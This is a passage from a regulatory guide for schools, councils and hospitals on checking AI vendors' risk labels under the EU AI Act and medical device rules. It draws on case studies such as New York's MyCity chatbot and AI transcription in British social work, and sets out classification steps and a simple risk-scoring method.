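A buyer could have discovered the main problem with this scanner in an afternoon. According to NBC Chicago, the FTC said in its filing that detection depends largely on the sensitivity the user chooses, and that higher sensitivity brings more false alarms. A school could have asked staff to walk through with laptops, binders and a few hidden knives at each setting, and counted the missed knives and false alarms. The test would have shown that the scanner could not do what the brochure promised, which was to catch every knife while letting laptops through without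 an alarm.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

In September 2023 New York City launched a chatbot that answered business owners' questions about city rules. The city built it with outside contractors on Microsoft's cloud platform and released it under its own name. The city was in effect its own provider, so it gave most of the assurances itself.

New York City officials understood the risk that their chatbot would give wrong answers. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, mentioned a lawsuit over an Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). A founder of one of the contractors praised Kim's team for working through concerns without letting them slow the project down. Business owners saw the city's name on the page and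 had little reason to doubt the answers.

Reporters exposed errors in New York City's chatbot in early 2024 by asking it questions. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), its answers included false claims that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. The city improved some answers, restricted the topics and added a warning not to treat the answers as legal advice. The warning defeated much of the chatbot's purpose, because the city had built it to explain the law to business owners.

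Nearly two years later, the city's technology office was still telling auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, had almost no hallucinations and drew negative feedback on about 2.25% of its answers. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office had based accuracy on the number of prompts it recorded, not the number of questions people asked. Based on questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. People were asking about 1,100 questions a month, so even at the higher rate about 80 a month would not have received an accurate answer.

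The feedback figure is true but can mislead. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 of the responses, 50 of them negatively. Dividing 50 by 2,200 gives about 2.3%, close to the office's figure, while dividing it by 70 gives 71%. Neither percentage measures accuracy. The first counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied, and the second probably makes the chatbot look worse than it was, since annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating.

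The auditors also tested the chatbot themselves. It refused to answer a question about business waste, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated it. Changing the word order or capitalization slightly could also affect whether it answered, which the auditors thought might disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English. The technology office rejected the auditors' recommendation of more structured testing, saying it already did such tests, but for 2023 it produced only a one-page summary.

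The city took the chatbot offline by 4 February 2026. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city could have found the worst errors before launch at almost no cost, because its own departments write and enforce the rules in question. Ten staff members asking ten questions each would have been a better test than anything the city has made public.

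### AI transcription in British social work

The newest case is less dramatic and closer to the council's summariser. Many British councils now use AI to transcribe social workers' conversations and turn them into case notes. Providers market these products as help with administrative tasks, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one such product in 2025. Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studied the use of these products in 17 local authorities.

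Councils have mostly relied on short pilots that measured time. Coram (2025), a children's charity, reported that social workers using a product called Magic Notes finished case notes and assessments 50–60% faster, and that the transcripts were more than 96% accurate against a target of 85%. Newcastle City Council also began with a pilot and then negotiated a 12-month contract, according to its public record, *Magic Notes*.

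The time savings seem real, but the accuracy figure covers only the transcript, and the case file may contain a summary that the AI wrote from it. If 96% refers to words, the transcript of an hour's conversation of 9,000 words would contain about 360 wrong ones. Most of those would be harmless, but a misheard "um" and a missing "not" count equally towards the percentage. Koenecke and colleagues similarly pointed out that an average error rate for Whisper can hide a few invented sentences.

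Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers that in their daily work they had found nonsense in place of names, and notes that falsely reported suicidal thoughts. The institute did not publish an error rate, so it's unclear how common such mistakes are or whether some products make more of them than others. Some social workers spent a few minutes checking a note, while others spent hours. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article from the British Association of Social Workers, reports that social workers who miss an error may face professional or legal consequences themselves.

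None of this proves that the products do more harm than good. The social workers in the study were overwhelmingly enthusiastic, and Parker accepts that AI notes may be as good as those of an overstretched social worker, or better, if staff use the products responsibly. But the idea that note-taking is merely administrative failed, because other people use the file to make decisions about a family, and some of it may end up in court.

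Councils had some warning. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that research commissioned by Beam, which makes Magic Notes, had already found that staff were correcting inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions, sometimes at length. A council could have used its pilot to compare 100 summaries with the recordings and count serious errors as well as minutes saved. Parker reports that tight resources pushed councils towards quick pilots, and that buyers still have no detailed information on how the products compare in accuracy or bias.

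### Sorting the cases

No authority appears to have overturned a provider's risk label under the EU AI Act so far. The classification rule doesn't apply yet, so this doesn't show that the labels are right. The six cases could not have led to such a decision because they all concern products used in the United States or Britain.

They fit the four ways a label misleads only partly:

| How the label misled | Cases | How strong the evidence is |
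|---|---|---|
| The provider misapplied the rule | Possibly Babylon | The regulator had concerns but seems to have published no finding on the class |
| The provider drew the intended purpose narrowly | Babylon's "not a diagnosis"; "administrative" transcription in social work | The providers' own statements, compared with how people use the products |
| The label may be correct, but the rule misses a local harm | Whisper and people who pause a lot; invented statements in social work notes | An experiment for Whisper; interviews without an error rate for social work |
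| The label became outdated | No clear case, though Evolv's false alarms rose when a school changed the setting | An allegation in the FTC's complaint |
| None of these: the accuracy claim itself was wrong or unsupported | Pieces, Evolv, MyCity | Settlements without admission for Pieces and Evolv; an audit and reporters' tests for MyCity |

The last row has the most cases, and a buyer who checked only the legal class would have missed all three. The table may lack a clear case of an outdated label simply because such cases are hard to see from outside.

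Publicised failures can't show how common failure is, because nobody knows how many other companies gave similar assurances and kept them. Reporters rarely write about products that work as promised, such as a chatbot that states the minimum wage correctly. Reporters and regulators also tend to look at widely used products, so a small supplier's bad product is less likely to attract attention. Many failures probably never come to light, for example when a doctor signs a note with an invented symptom and the recording no longer exists. The true failure rate could be much higher or lower than these cases suggest. Estimating it would require testing a random sample of the products that schools, hospitals and councils have bought, including those that nobody has complained about.

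## Checking the label against the EU's high-risk rules

A school or council can repeat the provider's classification using the provider's public material, the text of the law and an honest description of how its own staff will use the product. The buyer first describes the use and compares it with the purpose the provider states. It then looks for the use in Annex III, checks for profiling, applies the exemption filter, and looks at the other software the product works with. The result doesn't bind anyone, but it can give the buyer a specific objection to raise with the provider. A council outside the EU can use the method too.

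Most of the guidance on these steps is in the European Commission's draft guidelines. The final text may differ, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow the Commission's approach.

### Describing the real use

The description should cover who puts what into the product, who reads the output, and what that person does next. The last part matters most and is the easiest to leave out. A brochure for the school's assistant might say "Pupils get feedback on their essays", which leaves out any use in grading that could change the product's legal class. A more useful version might be: "Pupils paste in drafts, the assistant sends the teacher a report at the end of each unit, and some teachers look at the reports when they set grades."

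Managers often won't know this, so the school should ask teachers who have tried the product. It should also find out where the output ends up. A social worker may want a summary for one visit, but if the summary stays in the file, a colleague may rely on it a year later to decide how much help the family gets.

### Comparing it with the provider's purpose

Next, the buyer compares the instructions, terms of use and advertising, and marks every sentence about what the product is for. An exclusion in the terms doesn't protect the provider if its marketing promotes the excluded use. The European Commission also wants providers to describe what the product can do, and to state any limits clearly and consistently in all their material. Features are therefore worth checking too, such as a button that exports scores to a mark book.

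If the provider's material covers the school's planned use, the label has to reflect that use, and the school can check whether it does. If the provider has clearly and consistently ruled the use out, the label may be correct, and the school would be changing the product's purpose, which can make the school the provider in law. If the material is vague, as it often will be, the school can email the provider, describe its planned use and ask whether the product is intended for it.

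The class that follows from the provider's stated purpose shows whether the label is right. The class that would follow from what staff really do with the product is the better guide to the school's own rating, so it helps to keep the two apart from here on.

### Finding the use in Annex III

Article 6(2) of the Act makes a system high-risk if its intended use is on the Annex III list. The list groups specific uses under eight areas, including education, employment and essential services, and a product must match one of those uses, not just fall within an area. According to the European Commission, the list is exhaustive, so a provider or a regulator can't add a use because it seems similar or equally dangerous.

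Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list as it stands after the 2026 amendment. Four of the uses concern schools directly:

- deciding who gets into a school or which school they go to
- evaluating what pupils have learned
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- watching for cheating during tests

For councils, the main entry covers AI used to judge who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, and whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Another covers AI that sorts emergency calls. The employment entry is relevant to both schools and councils, since it covers software that screens job applicants or monitors teachers' performance.

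The entry on benefits also covers software that contractors use on a council's behalf. If a council pays a company to assess applications for home care, the software the company uses to do so is still on the list.

Small differences in purpose can move a product on or off the high-risk list. The European Commission classes a system that evaluates applicants' transcripts to recommend admission as high-risk, but not a chatbot that explains the admission requirements. Similarly, software that tells teachers which level a pupil belongs in is high-risk, but software that suggests courses to a pupil who is choosing for herself is not.

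If neither the stated purpose nor the real use is on the list, the legal check ends here for most school and council products. Products covered by device or other safety law can qualify as high-risk by a separate route. If the use is on the list, the product is high-risk unless the exemption applies.

### Checking for profiling

Profiling is the first thing to check because a product that profiles people can't use the filter, however minor its task. The European Commission describes profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation, behaviour or performance at work. AI products always meet the "automated" part. Grouping people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling, because an evaluation has to involve some prediction, assessment or judgement.

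The Commission expects many of the listed education systems to profile pupils. One of its examples is software that assigns children to public schools by home address, available places and whether a sibling already attends. The Commission regards this as profiling, even though the criteria look mechanical, so the provider can't use the filter. A product that only sorts applications by the year group applied for could be exempt.

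A summariser may go from reporting facts to evaluating a person in a single sentence. "The mother missed three of eight appointments" reports a fact, while "the mother engages poorly with services" evaluates her behaviour. It's unclear whether a few evaluative sentences would legally count as profiling, since the test concerns what the provider designed the system to do. A council could read 20 sample summaries and mark every evaluative sentence. If there are many, the provider should explain why it thinks the product doesn't evaluate anyone.

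Profiling doesn't put a product on the list, though. According to the Commission, a platform that tracks pupils' engagement and reports on it to teachers is not on the list if it only supports learning, even though it clearly evaluates pupils in some sense. Such a platform therefore doesn't need an exemption.

### Trying the exemption filter

Article 6(3) has four conditions, and a listed product that doesn't profile anyone needs to meet only one of them. The European Commission gives examples on both sides:

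| Condition | Probably exempt | Probably not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year group applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for a decision |
| Improving finished human work | Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording | Checking a finished decision and offering a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging grades that depart from a teacher's usual pattern, for a person to investigate | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
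| Preparatory task | Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Answering legal questions about one applicant's case |

The second condition covers products that only refine the result of work a person has already completed. A tool that tidies the language of a manager's finished promotion report can qualify, but not if it changes the rating.

The third condition allows the product a larger role, in which it may compare a completed decision with earlier ones and point out a discrepancy. A person may then change the decision after properly reviewing both the evidence behind it and the AI's output. The Commission's example of an exempt use in public administration excludes evaluating staff, so a school would probably lose the exemption if its head teacher used the flagged grades in a teacher's annual appraisal.

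Providers are likely to rely most on the fourth condition, since almost any output can look like preparation for something. The European Commission distinguishes general information from a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. An officer who receives the text of the housing rules still has to work out whether the applicant qualifies. If the product reports that the applicant qualifies, it has already done the assessment, and the officer only has to agree or disagree. The Commission therefore doesn't accept a specific recommendation as a preparatory task, even if the officer is free to ignore it.

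The Commission would classify two similar chatbots for benefits officers differently. It would exempt one that answers factual questions about an applicant, such as the person's age, but it considers one that answers legal questions about the applicant's claim high-risk because the answers influence the decision. If a single product does both, which seems common with foundation models, the provider would have to reliably prevent it from answering the legal questions or accept the high-risk class.

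The 2026 paper *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* argued that the exemption requires a judgement about the probability of significant harm. The European Commission's draft, however, doesn't require a separate assessment of harm. Under the draft, a product that meets a condition for exemption can be exempt even if some risks remain, as long as it doesn't materially influence decisions. This makes the rule easier to apply, but an exempt product is not necessarily safe.

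One of the Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with its rules. During an online test, a supervisor suspects a pupil of cheating and uses an AI system to check. The system analyses the pupil's typing and mouse movements and classifies them as consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this as improving a finished human activity. But the supervisor has only a suspicion, and the system seems to evaluate the pupil's behaviour, which is what profiling means. A provider can cite the example for now, but a school would be unwise to rely on it before the final guidelines appear.

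### Why a human reviewer isn't enough

The makers of all three example products point out that a person has the final say, but the European Commission gives this argument little weight. A product's purpose determines whether its use is on the list, and a product that proposes grades has the same purpose even if a teacher approves each one. For example, the Commission treats software that recommends a course level for each pupil as high-risk even though teachers can override it, because a wrong recommendation could damage a pupil's education.

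The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If oversight were enough to take a product out of the high-risk class, a provider that met this one requirement would be exempt from all the others.

Human involvement can help a provider only when the provider claims the exemption, as evidence that the product's task is narrow or preparatory. The provider can't qualify "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. So a buyer who is told that "a human is always in the loop" should ask what the product has already produced by the time the human sees it. If it has produced a score, a ranking or a recommendation, human review probably doesn't change the product's risk class.

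### Looking at the whole configuration

The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and exemptions for the individual parts then no longer count. This stops a provider from avoiding the high-risk class by dividing a product into parts that each look harmless. The same rule applies to AI agents, which carry out a chain of actions on their own, if the chain as a whole serves a high-risk purpose.

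Suppose the school has a grade calculator that averages teachers' marks using fixed weights. The Commission would exempt it as a narrow procedural task. Then someone feeds the essay-feedback assistant's scores straight into the calculator. The assistant was outside the list and the calculator was exempt, but together they evaluate pupils and produce a grade, which is a high-risk use. If the school connected them itself, the provider may never have intended that use, and the school may have created a high-risk system.

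A part can keep its exemption if it's separable and its output doesn't affect how individual cases are examined. A council can check this by following the output from one program to the next until it reaches a decision or a file. The IT department may know of connections that neither the provider nor the social workers would think to mention.

### The school's essay-feedback assistant

The most relevant Annex III entry here covers evaluating learning outcomes. The European Commission distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Summative evaluation leads to a grade or qualification, or measures what a pupil has achieved at the end of a course or term. Formative evaluation happens during the course or term and helps the pupil improve. In the Commission's view, only systems that contribute to summative evaluation belong in Annex III.

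As the provider describes it, the assistant comments on drafts and the teacher marks the final essay without seeing the comments. That feedback is formative, so the product is outside the high-risk list and the low-risk label seems right. The provider doesn't need an exemption from the list, so there should be none for this product in the EU database.

Suppose the assistant also produces a report on each pupil at the end of every unit, with a grade, strengths and weaknesses, and the teacher looks at these reports when setting the end-of-term grade. The Commission describes almost exactly this case and classes it as high-risk, even though the product still gives pupils formative feedback. Intermediate grades count too if they affect the final one. The exemption filter is unlikely to exempt the product, because a report on a pupil's strengths and weaknesses looks like profiling.

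The software can be identical in both versions. The versions differ in how the teacher uses the reports and whether the provider intended that use. The provider's label is wrong if the user guide suggests consulting the reports at grading time. If the provider clearly ruled this out and teachers do it anyway, the school is responsible.

The assistant could also end up on the list if it started telling teachers that a pupil was ready for the advanced group, because assessing the appropriate level of education is a separate entry. The school should therefore check new features against all four education uses, even after settling the question about grades.

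A court could read the Act more broadly than the Commission does. The Commission places adaptive learning systems, which measure what a pupil knows and choose the next exercise accordingly, outside the high-risk list because they generally don't make final decisions about a pupil's education. But the text of the Act, as Eduverse reproduces it, covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which seems to describe these systems. This hardly matters if the assistant only comments on essays, but a school whose software decides what each pupil studies next should treat the low-risk label as uncertain.

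### The council's case-note summariser

The entry on public benefits clearly covers social care. The European Commission's list of essential services includes long-term care, social assistance, housing support and childcare. But the entry applies only to systems that help evaluate who is eligible for a service, or help grant or withdraw it. A summary that a social worker reads before a routine visit does none of these things, so the product as sold is probably outside the high-risk list.

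That changes if the council uses the summaries to decide how many hours of home care someone gets. The Commission counts decisions about the level of a service as well as yes-or-no decisions, so this use puts the product on the list, though it may still be exempt. The Commission would exempt a product that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, as long as the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It would also exempt one that transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant, if the official was present and can check the summary.

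The condition about reviewing the reports is awkward for the council's provider, because the product's main attraction is that social workers don't have to read years of notes. The summariser saves less time than advertised if they still read the relevant ones. But if they rely on the summary alone, it becomes the main basis for the decision, and the argument for an exemption is weak. The council can check how often staff open the original notes after reading a summary, which most case-management systems can probably show.

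If the provider adds a rating of each person's need, the system is much more clearly high-risk. The Commission puts systems that set priorities for home care in that category because they affect who gets help. A need rating would also evaluate the person, which rules out the exemption.

Annex III's list of high-risk uses doesn't cover child protection well. A social worker who reads a summary to judge whether a child is safe isn't assessing eligibility for a benefit in the ordinary sense. Annex III has an entry on assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but it covers only law enforcement and bodies that act for it or support it. So a product that helps a council decide whether to investigate a family might be outside the list, although a mistake could do far more harm than getting someone's care hours wrong. Some lawyers may argue that protective services are a public service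 for which the council assesses eligibility, and the draft doesn't settle the point.

### Rating the harm when the list doesn't help

Another gap is software that checks homework or essays for plagiarism. The European Commission explains that the entry on cheating covers only monitoring during tests. It's less clear whether a plagiarism check that lowers a pupil's marks could count as evaluating learning outcomes. Software that monitors corridors and canteens for bullying is also outside the education list, though it could fall under the entry on biometrics if it identifies pupils by their faces.

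A plagiarism checker can seriously harm pupils. If a school runs 20,000 pieces of homework a year through one and it wrongly flags 1% of them, that makes 200 false alarms. If teachers recognise 80% of these as mistakes, the school still wrongly accuses pupils 40 times a year. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works for any product. The number of uncaught errors is the number of cases multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors that staff miss.

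Before a buyer has measured an error rate, it can give a product a provisional rating by scoring four things from 1 to 3:

| Factor | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a plausible bad error | Annoyance or a short delay | Lost marks, money or services, or serious distress | Injury, or loss of a home, a school place or a child's safety |
| People whose cases it handles in a year | Fewer than 50 | 50 to 500 | More than 500 |
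| Reversibility | Staff can fix it within days | Fixing it takes an appeal or several weeks | Nobody can fully undo it |
| Chance that staff notice before it does harm | At least 90% | 50% to 89% | Below 50% |

A total of 4 to 7 is low, 8 or 9 is medium and 10 to 12 is high. A product that handles only a few cases can get a moderate total even when the risk is grave, so any product that scores 3 for both severity and noticing should count as high whatever its total. The cut-offs are a rule of thumb and aren't based on any study, and a buyer whose products all come out high should change them.

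Here is how four products outside the list might score:

| Product and use | Severity | People | Reversibility | Noticing | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay feedback that plays no part in grades | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Low |
| Plagiarism checks on homework | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Medium |
| Chatbot that explains admission rules | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | High |
| Case-note summaries for child protection visits | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 | High |

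The chatbot's rating reflects the harm a wrong deadline could do. A family given the wrong date may miss its chance of a school place, and staff won't notice because they never see the conversation. The school could lower the score by making the chatbot show the official deadline next to every answer about dates. The essay assistant's low rating matches its label.

Human review should count under the last factor. FRA (2025) warns that human oversight isn't a blanket solution, because people rely too heavily on AI output or overlook its mistakes. The score should therefore reflect working conditions, such as whether the reviewer has the original document and enough time to read it. Omissions deserve particular suspicion, because a social worker may spot an invented brother in a summary but can't tell that an injury was left out without going back to the notes.

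The factors resemble those that the Commission must consider before adding a use to Annex III. According to Eduverse's text of Article 7, these include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how easily someone could reverse it. The Act is stricter about reversibility, because it never counts outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights as easy to reverse. The Commission must also consider whether people can realistically opt out and whether they are in a weak position compared with the deployer. Pupils and families in contact with social services are usually in a weak position, so a buyer may want to move a borderline product up a level.

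Article 7 also mentions the product's benefits. A buyer should weigh these when deciding whether to use the product but leave them out of the risk rating, because including them would make a very useful product look safer than it is.

Canada's federal government uses a longer version of this approach, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Departments fill in a questionnaire before they use software to make or support administrative decisions. Their answers determine which of four impact levels the system gets, and higher levels bring stricter duties. The organisation that will use the system rates it, as with the four-factor score, whereas the EU leaves classification to the provider. The Canadian questionnaire also covers topics such as data and design, so it should catch more problems than four scores can, but a single school would struggle to answer all of it.

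### The dispute over the filter

FRA sees the exemption filter as a possible loophole. It mainly argues that a system which seems only to support a decision can still change the outcome. For example, authorities may use software to analyse an asylum seeker's speech to help work out which country they come from. A provider could call this preparatory, but if the software is biased and no official corrects the mistake, the person may be denied asylum. Since providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, FRA wants the Commission to define the filter narrowly and monitor how providers use it.

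Others are more concerned that self-assessment itself is weak. In *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of FRA's report, Riehle writes that self-assessments often fall short because people lack the necessary knowledge and may do only the minimum. Privacy-Web adds that providers may be too optimistic about their own products. On this view, a narrower definition would help only if outsiders checked how providers applied it.

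The main argument for the filter is that it keeps the rules proportionate. The European Commission argues that the list should cover a limited set of uses without burdening most of the AI systems in those areas, and that the filter allows for differences between products with the same general purpose. The grade calculator is probably the best example. It is on the list because it helps determine pupils' final grades, but it only averages marks that teachers have already given. Without the filter, its maker would have to meet the full high-risk requirements.

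Lawmakers only partly accepted the argument about proportion. The Commission had proposed ending registration for exempt products, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept a simpler form of it.

FRA also wants a broad definition of AI that includes fairly simple statistical software, partly because some developers might otherwise relabel their products as traditional software to escape the Act. That concern seems reasonable, since simple software can discriminate too. But a broader definition creates a difficulty for FRA's position, because it puts more harmless programs on the list and so increases the need for a filter to remove them.

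The Commission's draft says that the conditions "must be interpreted narrowly", as FRA had asked, and rules out exempting products that score or rank people's files. Its examples are more generous, especially those on summaries and suspected cheating. The examples may matter more in practice, because providers will probably look for the one closest to their product before they read the general principles.

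Evidence could eventually change the rule. Under Article 6, the Commission may add a condition to the filter, but it must delete one if concrete and reliable evidence shows this is necessary to protect health, safety or fundamental rights. FRA wants the Commission to collect such evidence from the registers of exempt systems, among other sources. A register can show how many providers claim that their product is only preparatory. Councils and schools could report whether officials read the documents behind a summary, which a register can't show. If they found that officials rarely read them, the Commission would have a reason to narrow the exemption.

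## Checking the class of clinical software

Most clinical software that counts as high-risk under the AI Act does so because of medical device law, not Annex III. A hospital checking the risk label on its AI note-writer therefore has to ask whether the product is a medical device and, if so, which class it belongs in. The provider makes the initial decision on both questions.

### What makes software a medical device

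In the EU, Britain and the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. Use in a hospital isn't enough, so a program that only types up a surgeon's dictation isn't a medical device.

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), judges a product's purpose by the company's own material, including websites and sales presentations. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples of products that listen to a consultation and write it up. Two of them involve identical software that summarises a conversation for the doctor to review. Only one of these counts as a medical device, solely because the company advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

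As under the AI Act, a disclaimer doesn't undo such a claim. In another of the examples, the company calls its product administrative but offers an "insights" button that can suggest diagnoses, with a warning that these don't replace traditional methods. MHRA still treats the product as a device.

### The classes and who decides them

The EU sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It rises to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is also in class IIa or higher, and all other device software is in class I.

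Great Britain has the same four classes but still uses older EU rules to assign them. Diagnostic software belongs in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", the phrase at issue in the doubts about Babylon's class. According to MHRA, software meets this test if it supplies decisive information for a diagnosis. For example, a note-writing tool that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease would probably be in class IIa if the company expects doctors to base treatment on the estimate.

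The EU rule is broader than Great Britain's because it also covers information used to make treatment decisions. Software that suggests treatments but no diagnoses could therefore be in class I in Great Britain and class IIa in Northern Ireland, where the EU rules apply. A supplier that describes its product as class I should also say which of the two sets of rules it is using.

| Place | The maker can usually decide alone | Someone else must usually assess the product first |
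|---|---|---|
| EU | Class I | Classes IIa, IIb and III, by an outside body |
| Great Britain | Class I | Classes IIa, IIb and III, by an outside body |
| United States | Class I | Classes II and III, by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

Companies have to register devices of every class with the British regulator, the MHRA, and some hospitals may mistake this for approval. The MHRA's *Register medical devices to place on the market* explains that registration is not a form of accreditation, certification or endorsement, and forbids companies to present it as one. A supplier that offers its registration as proof that its product is "MHRA approved" is breaking this rule.

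### How the device class decides the AI Act class

A medical device counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act only if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that the AI Act builds on the existing device classes and doesn't change them.

For the hospital's note-writer, this leads to three possible results:

| The provider's position | Outside assessment under device law | High-risk under Article 6(1) |
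|---|---|---|
| Not a device | No | No |
| Class I device | Usually no | No |
| Class IIa device or higher | Yes | Yes, with duties from August 2028 |

A company that wrongly puts its product in class I avoids both the device assessment and the AI Act's high-risk duties. A regulator can challenge the class later, but only if someone notices the mistake.

Makers of some toys and machinery can avoid an outside assessment by following official standards, but the Commission says that the AI in these products stays in the high-risk class even if they do. This reasoning doesn't extend to class I medical devices, because device law doesn't normally require an outside assessment for them.

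Annex III covers AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency, so a triage product could be high-risk under Article 6(2) even if its maker had correctly put it in device class I. Annex III does not cover a note-writing tool that only summarises routine appointments.

The duties for class IIa products may also shrink. Under the 2026 amendment, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can limit some AI Act requirements for products already covered by safety laws that give equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. The amendment also provides that AI used only for convenience, automation or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone's health. A supplier may cite this exclusion for a minor feature inside a larger device, but it doesn't cover note-writing software that is itself a device.

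In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would rewrite Rule 11 and put some software in a lower class. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on any change, so a hospital should ask which version of Rule 11 the supplier applied.

### The note-writer, feature by feature

"AI note-writer" can mean anything from a transcription program to software that orders blood tests. The British column below follows the MHRA's examples. The other two columns are based on an interpretation of the general rules, which no regulator has confirmed for these products.

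| What the product does | Great Britain | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the conversation | Not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Summarises it for the doctor to review | Not a device | Unsettled | Probably not a device |
| Suggests codes for conditions the speakers named | Not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Suggests possible diagnoses | Device, probably class IIa | Device, class IIa or higher | Depends on urgency and on whether the doctor can check the reasoning |
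| Orders tests without asking the doctor | Device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device |

Clinical codes are standard labels for conditions and treatments in a patient's record. If the doctor says "asthma" and the product offers the code for asthma, it is only matching words. If nobody mentions asthma and the product works it out from the wheezing and the inhaler, it has made something close to a diagnosis. The MHRA exempts only the first kind of product. A supplier may describe both as "coding support", so the hospital should ask for a demonstration in which nobody names the condition.

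The MHRA also exempts products that turn a conversation into structured data, such as a list of current medicines, provided the doctor confirms each item and the product adds nothing new. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice*, a 2026 paper on cancer care, takes a stricter view. It accepts that drafting text for a person to sign is only documentation, but argues that software starts to look like a medical device once it writes separate items of data into the record or proposes orders that staff can carry out.

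A product can cross these lines after the hospital has bought it. A company can add a diagnosis feature with little work, and MHRA expects companies to reassess their product with every change. MHRA doesn't think a model's occasional unprompted diagnosis gives the product a medical purpose, but it expects companies to prevent such diagnoses through the product's design and to use warnings only as a last resort.

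In the hospital example, the provider's claim is therefore probably right in Britain as long as the product only drafts a summary, but that shouldn't settle the hospital's own rating. On the four-factor score for products outside the Annex III list, an allergy missing from the summary could injure a patient (3 points), and the product handles more than 500 people a year (3). Even if doctors notice most errors (2) and can correct the rest within weeks (2), the total is 10, which is a high rating.

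### NHS England's change of position

A year earlier, the same summariser would have needed medical device status. *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a law firm's note by Sinclair McAusland, says that the 2025 guidance from NHS England, which runs the health service in England, treated a transcription product as a medical device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose. According to a summary for family doctors by SSLMCs, NHS England then warned the whole service in June 2025 that any product that summarised consultations had to be at least a class I device, and that staff were not to use products that failed NHS standards.

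NHS England issued the warning because non-compliant products were already widely used, many as free trials, according to The Medical Republic's *NHS drops ‘medical device’ bomb on AI scribes in UK*. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reports that NHS England also told trusts, practices and individual clinicians they would be liable for using such products.

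Few suppliers seem to have met the standard. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of products marketed to British clinicians in the first half of November 2025, found 118 AI note-writers. Only nine openly claimed class I status, and the reviewers could find only six of those on the official register. The other 109 weren't necessarily breaking the rules. Some may only have transcribed speech, 15 of the 118 weren't available to British users, and a company can register a device without advertising it. Still, a doctor trying to follow the June warning would have had trouble finding out which products it allowed.

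In January 2026 NHS England published a registry of suppliers, who declare their own compliance. According to its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England only checks that each application is complete and doesn't endorse any supplier on the list. The registry does save the hospital some work by collecting suppliers' documents in one place.

On 29 July 2026 MHRA published its nine examples, and summarisers no longer needed device status. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), a law firm's article, calls this a clarification of existing rules, not a change in MHRA's approach. That may be true of MHRA, but hospitals had spent a year under an NHS England instruction that summarisers did need device status. On the same day, NHS England issued a new version of its registry notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, which still requires suppliers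 to hold "class 1 Medical Device Accreditation", although NHS England's updated guidance asks for registration only "as applicable".

A supplier that registered its summariser as a class I device in 2025 may now legitimately withdraw the registration without changing the software. Device makers have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The hospital would lose the protection of that duty, but it can ask the supplier to keep doing both.

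*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, leaves much of the checking to hospital boards. Boards have to understand what their product can do, make sure staff review its output, and have a process for spotting new functions that might turn the product into a medical device.

### The American rules on decision support

US law excludes some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

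- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
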